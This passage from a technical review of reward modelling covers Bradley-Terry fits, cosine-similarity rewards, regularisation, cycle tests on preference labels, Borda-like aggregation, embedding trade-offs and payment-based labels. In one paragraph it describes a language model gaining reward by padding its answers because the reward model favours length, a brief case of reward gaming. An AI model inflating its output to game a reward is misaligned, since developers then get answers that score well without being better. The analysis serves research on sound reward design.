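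Wang and colleagues used this second version to train another copy of Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of answers to difficult prompts, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley-Terry reward model. The Bradley-Terry model didn't reason before scoring, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the yes/no labels.

### Rewards from similarity

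Some methods skip the labels and use the embedding itself as a measure of quality. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, rewards a small "child" model for writing something similar to the answer of a larger "parent" model. The measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The reward is

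reward = max(0, cosine similarity)^*α*,

where the developer chooses *α*. This choice sets the distances between rewards, as three answers with similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 illustrate.

| *α* | Rewards | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.13, 0.41, 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.01, 0.11, 0.35 | 2.4 |

Plashchinsky trained GPT-2 models as children, with GPT-4o mini as the parent, on five short tasks, including mixing colours, naming antonyms and copying text. The similarity reward rose during training, while a reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise stayed close to zero because the child almost never answered correctly. The graded reward gave the child more to learn from. But Plashchinsky measured each method mainly by its own reward, so the results don't show how many answers became correct. On the copying task, the similarity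 reward levelled off at around 0.6 to 0.8, although a perfect copy would score 1. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic answers may score well and that the child will reproduce the parent's mistakes.

Cosine similarity may not have a meaningful scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study simple recommendation models that give each user and each item an embedding. To predict how much a user will like an item, these models multiply the two embeddings number by number and add up the results. Two items with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0. If we triple the first number for every item and divide the first number for every user by three, the predictions stay the same, but the items move to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their similarity becomes 0.8. Rescaling the second numbers in the same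 way instead would make it −0.8.

This freedom depends on how developers penalise large values in training. Steck and colleagues show that one common penalty allows it, while another gives a unique answer that may not match what people mean by similarity. They expect similar problems in deep networks.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if developers force every embedding to have length 1 during training, as many modern embedding models do. Rescaling one number in an embedding would then break that rule. Bouhsine also proves that cosine similarity and ordinary distance rank neighbours identically for such embeddings, but this doesn't establish which measure spaces them correctly. If three answers lie at angles of 0, 60 and 90 degrees from the parent's answer, their cosines are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the two steps are equal in cosine, but in degrees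 the first step is twice as large as the second.

People's ratings can provide the missing scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six embedding models on pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one model and 0.189 with another. Tacheny then used 5,749 rated pairs to fit an increasing function from each model's cosines to human ratings. On new pairs from the same benchmark, this reduced the average gap between cosine and human rating from 0.354 to below 0.02 for the E5 model.

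The corrected values no longer matched people's ratings on two other datasets, where raters had followed different instructions, though the six models still agreed with each other more than before the correction. The scale therefore came from the ratings, not the embeddings. Those ratings also had several levels, so they contained information about spacing that a single yes/no question doesn't provide.

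### When the fitted scale has no limit

When a reward head is trained, the labels are supposed to set the scale of the rewards. They can't if some choice of weights gives the winner a higher reward in every training comparison. Each time those weights are doubled, every observed result becomes more probable, so no finite scale fits best.

In ten example comparisons, the winner's embedding always exceeds the loser's by 1 on a single feature. A standard remedy, ridge regularisation, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared weight from the log-probability of the labels.

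| Strength of the penalty | Fitted reward gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| none | infinite | 100% |

The ten labels are the same in every row, so the penalty alone determines the gap between the responses. Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty. Without a penalty, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

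Perfect separation is easy when embeddings are long. If the embedding has at least as many numbers as there are comparisons, we can usually solve for weights that score every winner exactly 1 above its loser. An embedding with 4,000 numbers could fit 4,000 comparisons perfectly even if the raters had chosen at random. Larger datasets are harder to separate with fixed embeddings, but training the language model as well lets the embeddings change to fit the labels.

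The distances between rewards may grow unevenly. Developers could correct the growth by changing the penalty *β* in the next stage of training only if every reward grew by the same factor. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The first is compared with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap, but the single comparison makes the estimate of the second gap infinite. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, a model trained on this reward would choose it despite its true reward of 0.

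Zhu and colleagues' remedy replaces each label during training with a mixture of the label and the model's current prediction, so that rarely compared options have less influence. Other methods add imaginary results. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a prior equivalent to giving every competitor one extra win and one extra loss. If A beats B five times out of five, adding one imaginary win for each side makes the gap in their scores 1.79, and adding half a win for each makes it 2.40. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry reward models tend to push their predicted probabilities towards 1, and limits the gap with a different penalty.

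Developers often train a reward model for only one pass through the data, because its predictions on new comparisons can get worse after that. Wang and colleagues trained all their non-reasoning reward models for one pass. The learning rate and the number of passes therefore help set the unit of the reward, along with the label noise that sets it in Thurstone's model.

### Close embeddings and surface features

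A reward head gives two responses the same reward if they have the same embedding, and a linear head needs large weights to give similar embeddings very different rewards. This is a problem when a small change in the text matters a great deal, such as when one wrong symbol breaks a program.

Xie and colleagues show that the size of a training update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the two embeddings, so pairs with close embeddings have less effect on training. With a fixed embedding and a linear head, one update changes the reward gap in proportion to the square of that distance. If two pairs have the same prediction error but the embeddings in one are ten times closer together, its reward gap changes by a hundredth as much.

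On RewardBench, pairs of answers to reasoning problems had the closest embeddings and received the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues corrected this by weighting each pair in inverse proportion to the distance between its embeddings. Accuracy on the reasoning category rose by more than five points in some of their tests, which suggests that the embeddings contained the relevant differences and that ordinary training had underused them.

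The opposite problem arises when an embedding makes an irrelevant feature easy to find. If the longer response wins 80% of the comparisons in a dataset, a head that uses only "longer or shorter" will give the longer one a reward 1.39 higher. A language model trained on this reward can gain the same 1.39 by adding padding, even though length might be a reasonable guide to quality in existing responses, where it often comes with useful detail. Wang and colleagues list length among the features that reward models are known to wrongly reward.

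*RLBFF* provides some evidence of how much style can affect a reward model's judgments. RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the better response also has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, in which the worse response does. The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell from 89.2% on the easy pairs to 64.2% on the hard ones. The accuracy of the model trained on many principles fell only from 85.5% to 80.5%, perhaps because style affects the score less when the model is asked whether a response is accurate.

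The training pairs also determine which features the head learns. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, if every losing response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format or refusals without learning to recognise subtle falsehoods.

### The same labels in both kinds of model

We can compare the measurement and embedding approaches using an example in which the same 20 raters say yes or no to each of four responses, and responses C and D have the same embedding. For simplicity, we assume that the raters are equally strict and that the reward head can fit any reward for each distinct embedding.

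| Response | Yeses out of 20 | Rasch-type reward | Embedding-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1.39 | 0 |
| D | 16 | 1.39 | 0 |

The Rasch-type model estimates each response's score from its own labels. The embedding-based model can't separate C from D, so it fits one reward to their combined 20 yeses and 20 noes. D therefore gets the same reward as B, although 16 raters approved of D and only 10 approved of B.

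If C and D started out equally likely, penalised training with *β* = 1 would make D 16 times as likely as C under the Rasch-type rewards but leave them equally likely under the embedding-based rewards. A richer embedding might separate C and D, but it would also give the head more ways to fit the labels perfectly.

Sharing labels is sometimes reasonable. If C had received 9 yeses and D 11, the difference could easily be chance, and combining their labels would reduce the standard error from about 0.45 to 0.32. With the actual labels, the embedding-based model gives the same standard error of 0.32, but both rewards are wrong by 1.39.

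Suppose the language model writes a fifth response, E, which nobody has judged. The Rasch-type model can't score it. The embedding-based model will give it about 1.39 if its embedding is close to A's. A linear head would give it 0.69 if its embedding were halfway between A's and B's. If E has the same embedding as C and D, it gets 0, but we can't tell whether it is as bad as C or as good as D. Rubric Response Theory partly combines the two approaches because it predicts a criterion's difficulty from text but still needs labels to score a response.

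### Which errors the usual checks reveal

People who build measurement models usually compare the observed number of yeses with the number the model predicts, for each response, rater and criterion. This check would reveal the problem with C and D. If both have a reward of 0, the model predicts 10 yeses for each, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the observed 4 and 16 are each 2.7 standard deviations away. But the check needs several labels for each response. With one label each, C might get a no and D a yes, which would be unsurprising if each had a 50% chance of a yes.

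Developers of embedding-based models usually measure accuracy on held-out comparisons. Among the four responses, five pairs have a clear winner. The embedding-based rewards get only two right (A over B and A over C) and tie on the other three. But a benchmark with thousands of pairs may contain few like C and D, so the rewards' overall accuracy on it could still be high.

Checking whether the predicted probabilities are correct on average doesn't help either. The model predicts a 50% chance of a yes for all 40 labels on C and D, and exactly half of them are yes. Its predictions are therefore *calibrated*, even though they are wrong for both responses.

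| Error | Observed and predicted yeses in a measurement model | Accuracy of an embedding-based model on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Different responses share a reward | doesn't arise, since each response has its own reward | visible only if the test includes enough similar pairs |
| One rater or criterion works differently | visible with enough linked labels | lowers accuracy without showing the cause |
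| All rewards are too far apart | visible, because predicted yes rates are too extreme | invisible, because the order is the same |
| The reward follows length instead of quality | visible only if the raters themselves don't favour length | visible only if the test includes good short responses |
| The rule fails on new kinds of text | can't be tested, because there is no rule for new text | visible if the test includes such text |
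| All raters share a bias | invisible | invisible if the test labels share it |

Developers could combine the two kinds of check by collecting many labels for each of a few hundred responses held out of training. Comparing the reward model's prediction for each response with the response's observed yes rate would reveal pairs like C and D, as well as rewards that are too far apart. The responses would have to include some that the language model wrote late in training, since a reward model may be accurate on its original data but wrong about the text that training later produces.

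## What happens when the labels fit no single scale?

Measurement models and embedding-based reward models both give each response one number. Sometimes no set of numbers can reproduce the raters' choices, even with more labels or a more detailed embedding. For comparisons, developers can check for this with a simple test.

### The cycle test

Because log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model are differences in reward, they cancel if we go round a cycle from A to B to C and back to A:

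(*r*_A − *r*_B) + (*r*_B − *r*_C) + (*r*_C − *r*_A) = 0.

The log-odds around any cycle must therefore sum to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse when chains of comparisons connect all the responses. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of rewards fits every win rate exactly, and it is unique apart from an added constant. To find it, we give one response a reward of 0 and add log-odds along any chain of comparisons to get the others. Every chain to a given response gives the same reward because the log-odds around each cycle sum to zero.

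Here are three sets of win rates, with their log-odds in brackets.

| | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 73% (1) | 88% (2) | 5% (−3) | 0 |
| Second set | 73% (1) | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) | 2 |
| Third set | 67% (0.69) | 67% (0.69) | 67% (0.69) | 2.08 |

Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit the first set exactly. No rewards fit the second because A's lead over C is too small, although its majorities consistently rank A first, B second and C third. In the third set, even the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a *Condorcet cycle*.

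A Condorcet cycle rules out a single scale under any response curve that rises with the difference in reward. Without such a cycle, a nonzero sum of log-odds around a loop of comparisons may only mean that the logistic curve is wrong. For example, the Case V win rates for three responses spaced 1 unit apart (76%, 76% and 92%) have log-odds that sum to about −0.15 around the loop, but the sum is exactly zero if we replace the log-odds with Φ⁻¹ of each win rate.

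The test requires raters to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Datasets with only two responses per prompt contain no cycles, so they can't fail the test. The test also needs many labels. With 100 labels on each of three pairs and nearly even splits, the sum has a standard error of about 0.35, so only sums beyond about 0.7 could be distinguished from chance.

### Where cycles come from

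Raters who value different things can produce a Condorcet cycle even if each is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single AI model's circular choices may likewise come from a mixture of several rankings, each coherent.

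Unequal discrimination can make labels fail the test even when all raters agree on the order. When half the raters were careful and half chose at random, pooling compressed the large gaps, and the log-odds around that cycle sum to 1.00 instead of 0. Real people also differ in discrimination. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. For each step in the true difference, the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive.

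The third cause, and the subject of Xing's paper, is that people pay more attention to some differences than to others.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing models the log-odds of choosing the first response as

log-odds = *η* + *β*Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after full deliberation. The multiplier *β* measures how much of this difference the rater notices, and it can vary from pair to pair. The term *η* covers default habits, such as choosing whichever response comes first or sounds more confident. The formula is motivated by economic models of *rational inattention*, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information.

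If *β* is the same for every pair and there are no default habits, the labels fit a single scale and attention only changes the scale's unit. If *β* varies, the sums around cycles generally aren't zero.

A nearly even vote can mean that two responses are close in quality or that raters missed most of the difference. Suppose two summaries differ in quality by 0.1, and raters notice the whole difference (*β* = 1). Two computer programs differ by 2 because one has a security flaw, but raters barely notice it (*β* = 0.05). In both cases the log-odds are 0.1 and the better response wins 52.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a reward gap of 0.1, so training would hardly favour the secure program. Xing describes the first pair as hard to judge because the responses are close and the second as hard because the difference is hidden, and argues that hidden differences matter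 most for AI safety.

Choices alone can't tell us which kind of pair we have. To prove this, Xing takes any set of rewards *v* and any attention multipliers, and sets the default habit for each pair to

*η* = observed log-odds − *β*(*v*₁ − *v*₂).

Substituting this into the first formula gives exactly the observed log-odds, so the choices are compatible with every set of rewards, including one that ranks the responses backwards.

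Even if we assume there are no default habits, we can still choose attention *β* = observed log-odds/(*v*₁ − *v*₂) for each pair. This works for any rewards that rank each pair the way the majority does, so the choices determine at most the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. The distances are lost because attention can take any value for any pair. A developer who could justify assuming equal attention within some group of pairs would recover information about distances there.

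Passing the cycle test doesn't prove that the reward measures quality either. If each response gets a fixed advantage from its confident tone, that advantage adds to its reward and cancels around every cycle. The labels then fit one scale perfectly, but that scale mixes quality with tone.

Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. Suppose two responses differ by 1, we know *β*, there are no default habits, and we want to find the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 labels if *β* is 1 and at least 325 if *β* is 0.1. A label is most unpredictable when votes split evenly, but if *β* is 0, it contains no information about quality.

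### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model whether or not the labels pass the cycle test. Xing gives an example in which the majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the fitted ranking is wrong. Responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. For a small *ε*, the log-odds are *ε* for A over B, *ε* for A over C and 5*ε* for B over C. People easily see that B is better than C but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either.

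When log-odds are small, fitting the model is nearly the same as minimising squared errors in the log-odds. If we set C's reward to 0 and write *x* for A's and *y* for B's, the fit minimises

(*x* − *y* − *ε*)² + (*x* − *ε*)² + (*y* − 5*ε*)².

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2*x* − *y* = 2*ε* and 2*y* − *x* = 4*ε*. The solution is *x* = 8*ε*/3 and *y* = 10*ε*/3, so B ranks above A.

The same reversal occurs when *ε* isn't tiny. The table shows the exact fit for *ε* = 0.4, with rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

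| Pair | True gap | Attention *β* | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

The fitted win rates are wrong for every pair, but each response's average win rate is right. In both columns, A wins 59.9% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64.1%. B gets the higher reward because its wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

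### The hidden voting rule

This is a case of a theorem from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). If developers sample all pairs equally often and each response can have any reward, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response. Elections have long used the same rule, called *Borda count*.

Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward although most raters put A first. These win rates follow the same pattern as Xing's example, with A narrowly beating both others and B beating C by a wide margin, but here the cause is a difference in values. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

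The result also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Without C, A would rank above B. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three raters who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first.

Later work studied rewards that must be a simple function of an embedding. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that no linear reward can implement Borda count in general. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates the limitation with three responses whose embeddings are 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order but can never put the middle one first.

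A linear Bradley-Terry reward can even contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that when raters disagree about many pairs, large weights increase the loss, which limits the total weight the model can use. Pairs with very different embeddings have the most influence over how that weight is distributed, so the model can misorder a pair with similar embeddings even when everyone agrees about it. The same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. For linear rewards, they prove that in an idealised setting the reward matches unanimous preferences if comparisons are spread evenly over all directions, with equal distances between embeddings, though it can still contradict majorities.

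Nasipuri and colleagues instead penalise a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference that it gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, their method made 16.12% fewer such errors than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

### What the embedding hides

An embedding affects the cycle test because the reward model can't represent a disagreement between responses that have the same embedding. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures this with the *excess loss*, which is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a model that predicts every pooled win rate exactly. The loss is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the raters' choices.

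They prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

To compute the first part, we average the win rates of all pairs that have the same embedding. The embedding loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true win rates and these averages, so it measures the detail that the embedding discards. The agreement cost is the divergence between the averages and the win rates that the fitted rewards imply. If the averages fail the cycle test, no reward can make this divergence zero.

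Their example has three responses with two yes/no features each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. An embedding that contains only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. The table gives the losses per comparison of two different responses, with the best possible rewards.

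| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.082 bits | 0 | 0.082 bits |
| Both features | 0 | 0.082 bits | 0.082 bits |

With one feature, the wins and losses average out to 50%, and equal rewards fit that perfectly. With both features, the cycle becomes visible, but equal rewards are still the best fit, so the total loss stays the same and only moves from one column to the other.

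Dong and colleagues prove that if each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions made by the smaller one, then as embedding size grows, the average squared error from merging responses can't increase and a lower bound on how often cycles appear can't decrease. They conclude that an embedding can be too detailed as well as too coarse.

The researchers tested this on simulated data and three sets of human judgments. Jester contains ratings of jokes, which they converted into choices, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains judgments of conversations with AI models. They embedded the items with pretrained language encoders, grouped items with the same embedding and fitted one reward to each group. As the embedding's dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though for MT-Bench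 the researchers say only that it may be.

If a larger embedding keeps every distinction a smaller one makes, it can reproduce any reward built on the smaller one, so the lowest achievable total can't rise with dimension. If the measured total rises past the intermediate optimum, the fitting procedure hasn't found the best rewards. Overfitting to a sample of pairs doesn't explain the rise, since the researchers measured the loss on the full datasets. A rising agreement cost shows disagreement that the coarser embedding had averaged away, so it isn't in itself a reason to prefer the coarser embedding. Coarser embeddings can still help when labels are scarce.

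Training the embedding and the reward together doesn't reliably help. Dong and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of fitting rewards and shifting towards higher-reward responses don't necessarily reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss grew.

The problem also arises without a separate reward model. Dong and colleagues derive a similar split for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on choices. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that DPO still relies on an implicit difference in reward, so it also raises the question of whose preferences count.

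### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for cycles in 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers. The competitors are whole models instead of single responses. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing split the observed log-odds into a part that rewards can fit and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In 2,000 simulations of voters who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, chance alone produced an average remainder of 2.5%, and one as large as the observed remainder was rare (*p* = 0.008).

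The evidence that no single scale fits is fairly good but depends on how ties are treated, and ties were 31% of comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win for each side weakened the result (*p* = 0.06). The result disappeared when Xing also included pairs with few votes.

The evidence that attention is the cause is much weaker. Coding questions had the largest cyclic share, 8.1% compared with 4.5% expected by chance, but this difference could itself be due to chance (*p* = 0.088). Mathematics questions showed no excess, which counts against the attention explanation because mathematical errors can also be hard to spot. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people on different prompts could produce the same cycles.

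Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test of whether votes fit a model with a chosen response curve, such as Thurstone's or Bradley-Terry's. They fit the scores to half the votes and measure how far the win rates in the other half are from the model's predictions. They compare this distance with its typical size in simulated data that fit the model.

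On Chatbot Arena votes, both curves fitted the nine models with the most comparisons reasonably well. Only about 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for misfit, compared with about 60% for 21 models. The test can detect smaller departures when there are more models, so the higher rate doesn't show that the misfit itself grew. Makur and Singh also tracked which answer appeared first, so a habit of favouring the first answer would count as misfit too.

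### The matching test for yes/no labels

If raters answer one yes/no question about each response, we can't detect a second scale from the labels, because we can always order the responses along a line by their yes rates. To test whether a single scale fits, we need labels for the same responses on several criteria or from several identified raters.

The clearest sign that no single scale fits is a reversal, where response A has a higher yes rate than B on accuracy but a lower one on style. If the chance of a yes rises with quality on each criterion, a reversal rules out a single scale whatever the exact shape of the curves, as a Condorcet cycle does. But establishing the yes rates for individual responses requires repeated labels.

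With one label per criterion, psychometricians test *unidimensionality* by looking at correlations across many responses. Suppose one normally distributed quality lies behind four criteria, and raters' impressions on each criterion equal that quality plus independent normal noise. The correlation between the impressions on any two criteria is then the product of two numbers, one for each criterion. It follows that

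*ρ*₁₂ × *ρ*₃₄ = *ρ*₁₃ × *ρ*₂₄,

where *ρ*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second criteria. Statisticians can estimate these correlations from yes/no labels. If the four numbers are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, both sides equal 0.16. If the first two criteria concern accuracy and the last two style, the correlations might instead be 0.64 within each topic and 0.16 between topics. The left side is then 0.41 and the right side 0.03, so one quality isn't enough. In practice, analysts often fit models with one and two latent qualities and check whether the second improves predictions on new labels.

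*Fit statistics* help to find the criterion or rater that doesn't fit the scale. If *p* is the predicted chance of a yes, we subtract *p* from each label (1 or 0), square the result and divide by *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 90%, a yes gives 0.11 and a no gives 9, and the average is 1 if the prediction is right. A criterion with an average well above 1 gets too many surprising labels, perhaps because it measures something else. If a criterion's average is well below 1, its labels are more predictable than the model predicts, as happens when it discriminates unusually well or nearly repeats another criterion.

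Rubric Response Theory found that a single quality didn't explain all the dependence between criteria, and that the remaining dependence was concentrated among similarly worded ones. This suggests repeated criteria more than a second quality, at least for one AI judge.

### Giving up the single number

Some researchers respond to cycles by directly modelling the preference between two responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model that represents each response as a vector and computes a score for each pair. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, but the score doesn't have to be a difference between two rewards, so the model can represent cycles.

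Developers then need a way to train on pairwise preferences. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mixture of responses that, on average, wins at least half its comparisons against any alternative. For the Condorcet cycle in the first table, the mixture contains A, B and C in equal shares. In Xing's example and the vote among five raters, it contains only A, which beats both rivals. The method corresponds to a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies to AI alignment.

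A theoretical argument also supports Nash learning when people want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far a method's average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable in the worst case. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee. RLHF has a worse one, and its shortfall has no limit if developers don't draw the compared responses independently. These worst-case results don't show how much satisfaction RLHF loses on typical data.

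A single reward may still be adequate because the misfit may be small. On Chatbot Arena, the best rewards lost 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the exact win rates, or about 0.0013 bits after Xing allowed for sampling noise. Using Xing's approximation, knowing the win rates improves prediction by about 0.09 bits per vote over guessing, so the rewards capture nearly all of that improvement. The cyclic share is 4.2% in the real votes, far below the 31% in Xing's example of a reversed ranking. But even a small misfit can reverse the order of two nearly equal responses. Arena scores also average over many prompts, so disagreements may be larger for individual responses, which reward models have to score.

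A single reward also requires far fewer evaluations. Picking the best of 64 responses takes 64 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgments.

The better choice depends on why the labels fail the test. If raters want different things, there may be no common quality to recover, and a single reward amounts to a voting rule that nobody chose. Developers could choose a rule openly or train separate rewards for different groups. If raters agree about quality but differ in discrimination or attention, a common scale exists, and the cycles come from how people judge. A general preference model would then reproduce those errors. As Xing notes, such a model can learn the observed win rates without revealing the underlying quality, so it would still treat the two programs as almost equally good.

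## What extra information would turn an order into distances?

A rater who picks a secure program over a flawed one doesn't reveal how much the flaw matters. Developers can ask for more than a choice, or record something about how the rater made it. This extra information might settle what choices leave open: the scale's zero point, its unit, its shape (the relative sizes of its distances), and how rewards compare across prompts or raters.

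### Why choices can't settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a training method can't always pick the model its developer prefers if it uses only choices between responses to the same prompt.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. They agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they would supply identical labels. The training method would therefore pick the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they didn't prefer.

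Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and the other makes two spelling and style improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but is far worse overall. Real training involves trade-offs too. When they trained a model on choices with DPO, its average loss fell, but its loss rose on 27 of 100 held-out examples.

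The theorem covers only error-free choices within a prompt. A rater could also choose between packages of changes, such as correcting the medical error or fixing both the spelling and the style. That choice is also binary, but it would distinguish the two developers in the proof.

Noisy choices contain information about distance under the Bradley-Terry model, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that it is the wrong kind, because a win rate measures how reliably people prefer one response rather than how much the difference matters. For example, a response with an obvious spelling mistake may lose nearly every comparison with a corrected copy, and a response with dangerous medical advice may lose just as often to an accurate one. Bradley-Terry would give both pairs the same reward gap, even though the medical error matters far more.

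### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their remedy is to ask raters about money. The rater picks the better response and states the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. Training then minimises

(reward of better response − reward of worse response − payment)².

A $5 improvement therefore counts as much as five $1 improvements. This fixes the distances between responses to a prompt and gives all prompts the same unit. Each prompt still has its own zero point, but Whitfill and Slocum prove that this doesn't affect which model has the highest average reward.

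Five hired raters gave more than 25,000 such judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They estimated that stating a payment took 6–10% more time than simply choosing. A model trained on payments predicted the payments for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is weak evidence, since only the first model was trained to predict payments. A fairer comparison would have first fitted a curve from the second model's rewards to payments.

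A better test compared payments with a separate judgment. Raters saw two models that differed on three prompts, gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, and said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the payment method was right in 44 and the choice method in 16, counting both as right when the rater was indifferent. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one because it looked promising.

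They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real labels. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate how important each difference was and to classify it as one of substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
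| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments seem to have shifted learning from style to substance, as intended. But both versions agreed with raters barely more often than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures. The result also depended heavily on the penalty *β*. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raised unweighted agreement to 65.0% with payments and left it at 50.0% with choices.

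The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but these raters were valuing answers to other people's questions. The method also assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value to a rater. Some of the labels weren't in money, because the team also asked raters to value improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

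Comparing payments between raters requires a further assumption, that the errors each rater saw varied similarly in severity. The team divided each rater's payments by their standard deviation so that raters who named large sums wouldn't dominate. If one rater saw mostly spelling slips and another mostly dangerous errors, this could make a $1 slip and a $10 error count equally. Having raters label the same pairs could reveal the problem, but no two raters labelled the same training pair. On a small separate set that they shared, their judgments agreed about 67% of the time.

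### Ranking the gaps

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only evidence of which gaps are larger, not a number for each gap. If response B lies between A and C, and the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from B to C, then B is closer to C. With many responses, such comparisons narrow down the position of each one. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, an order of differences determines a scale up to its zero point and unit.

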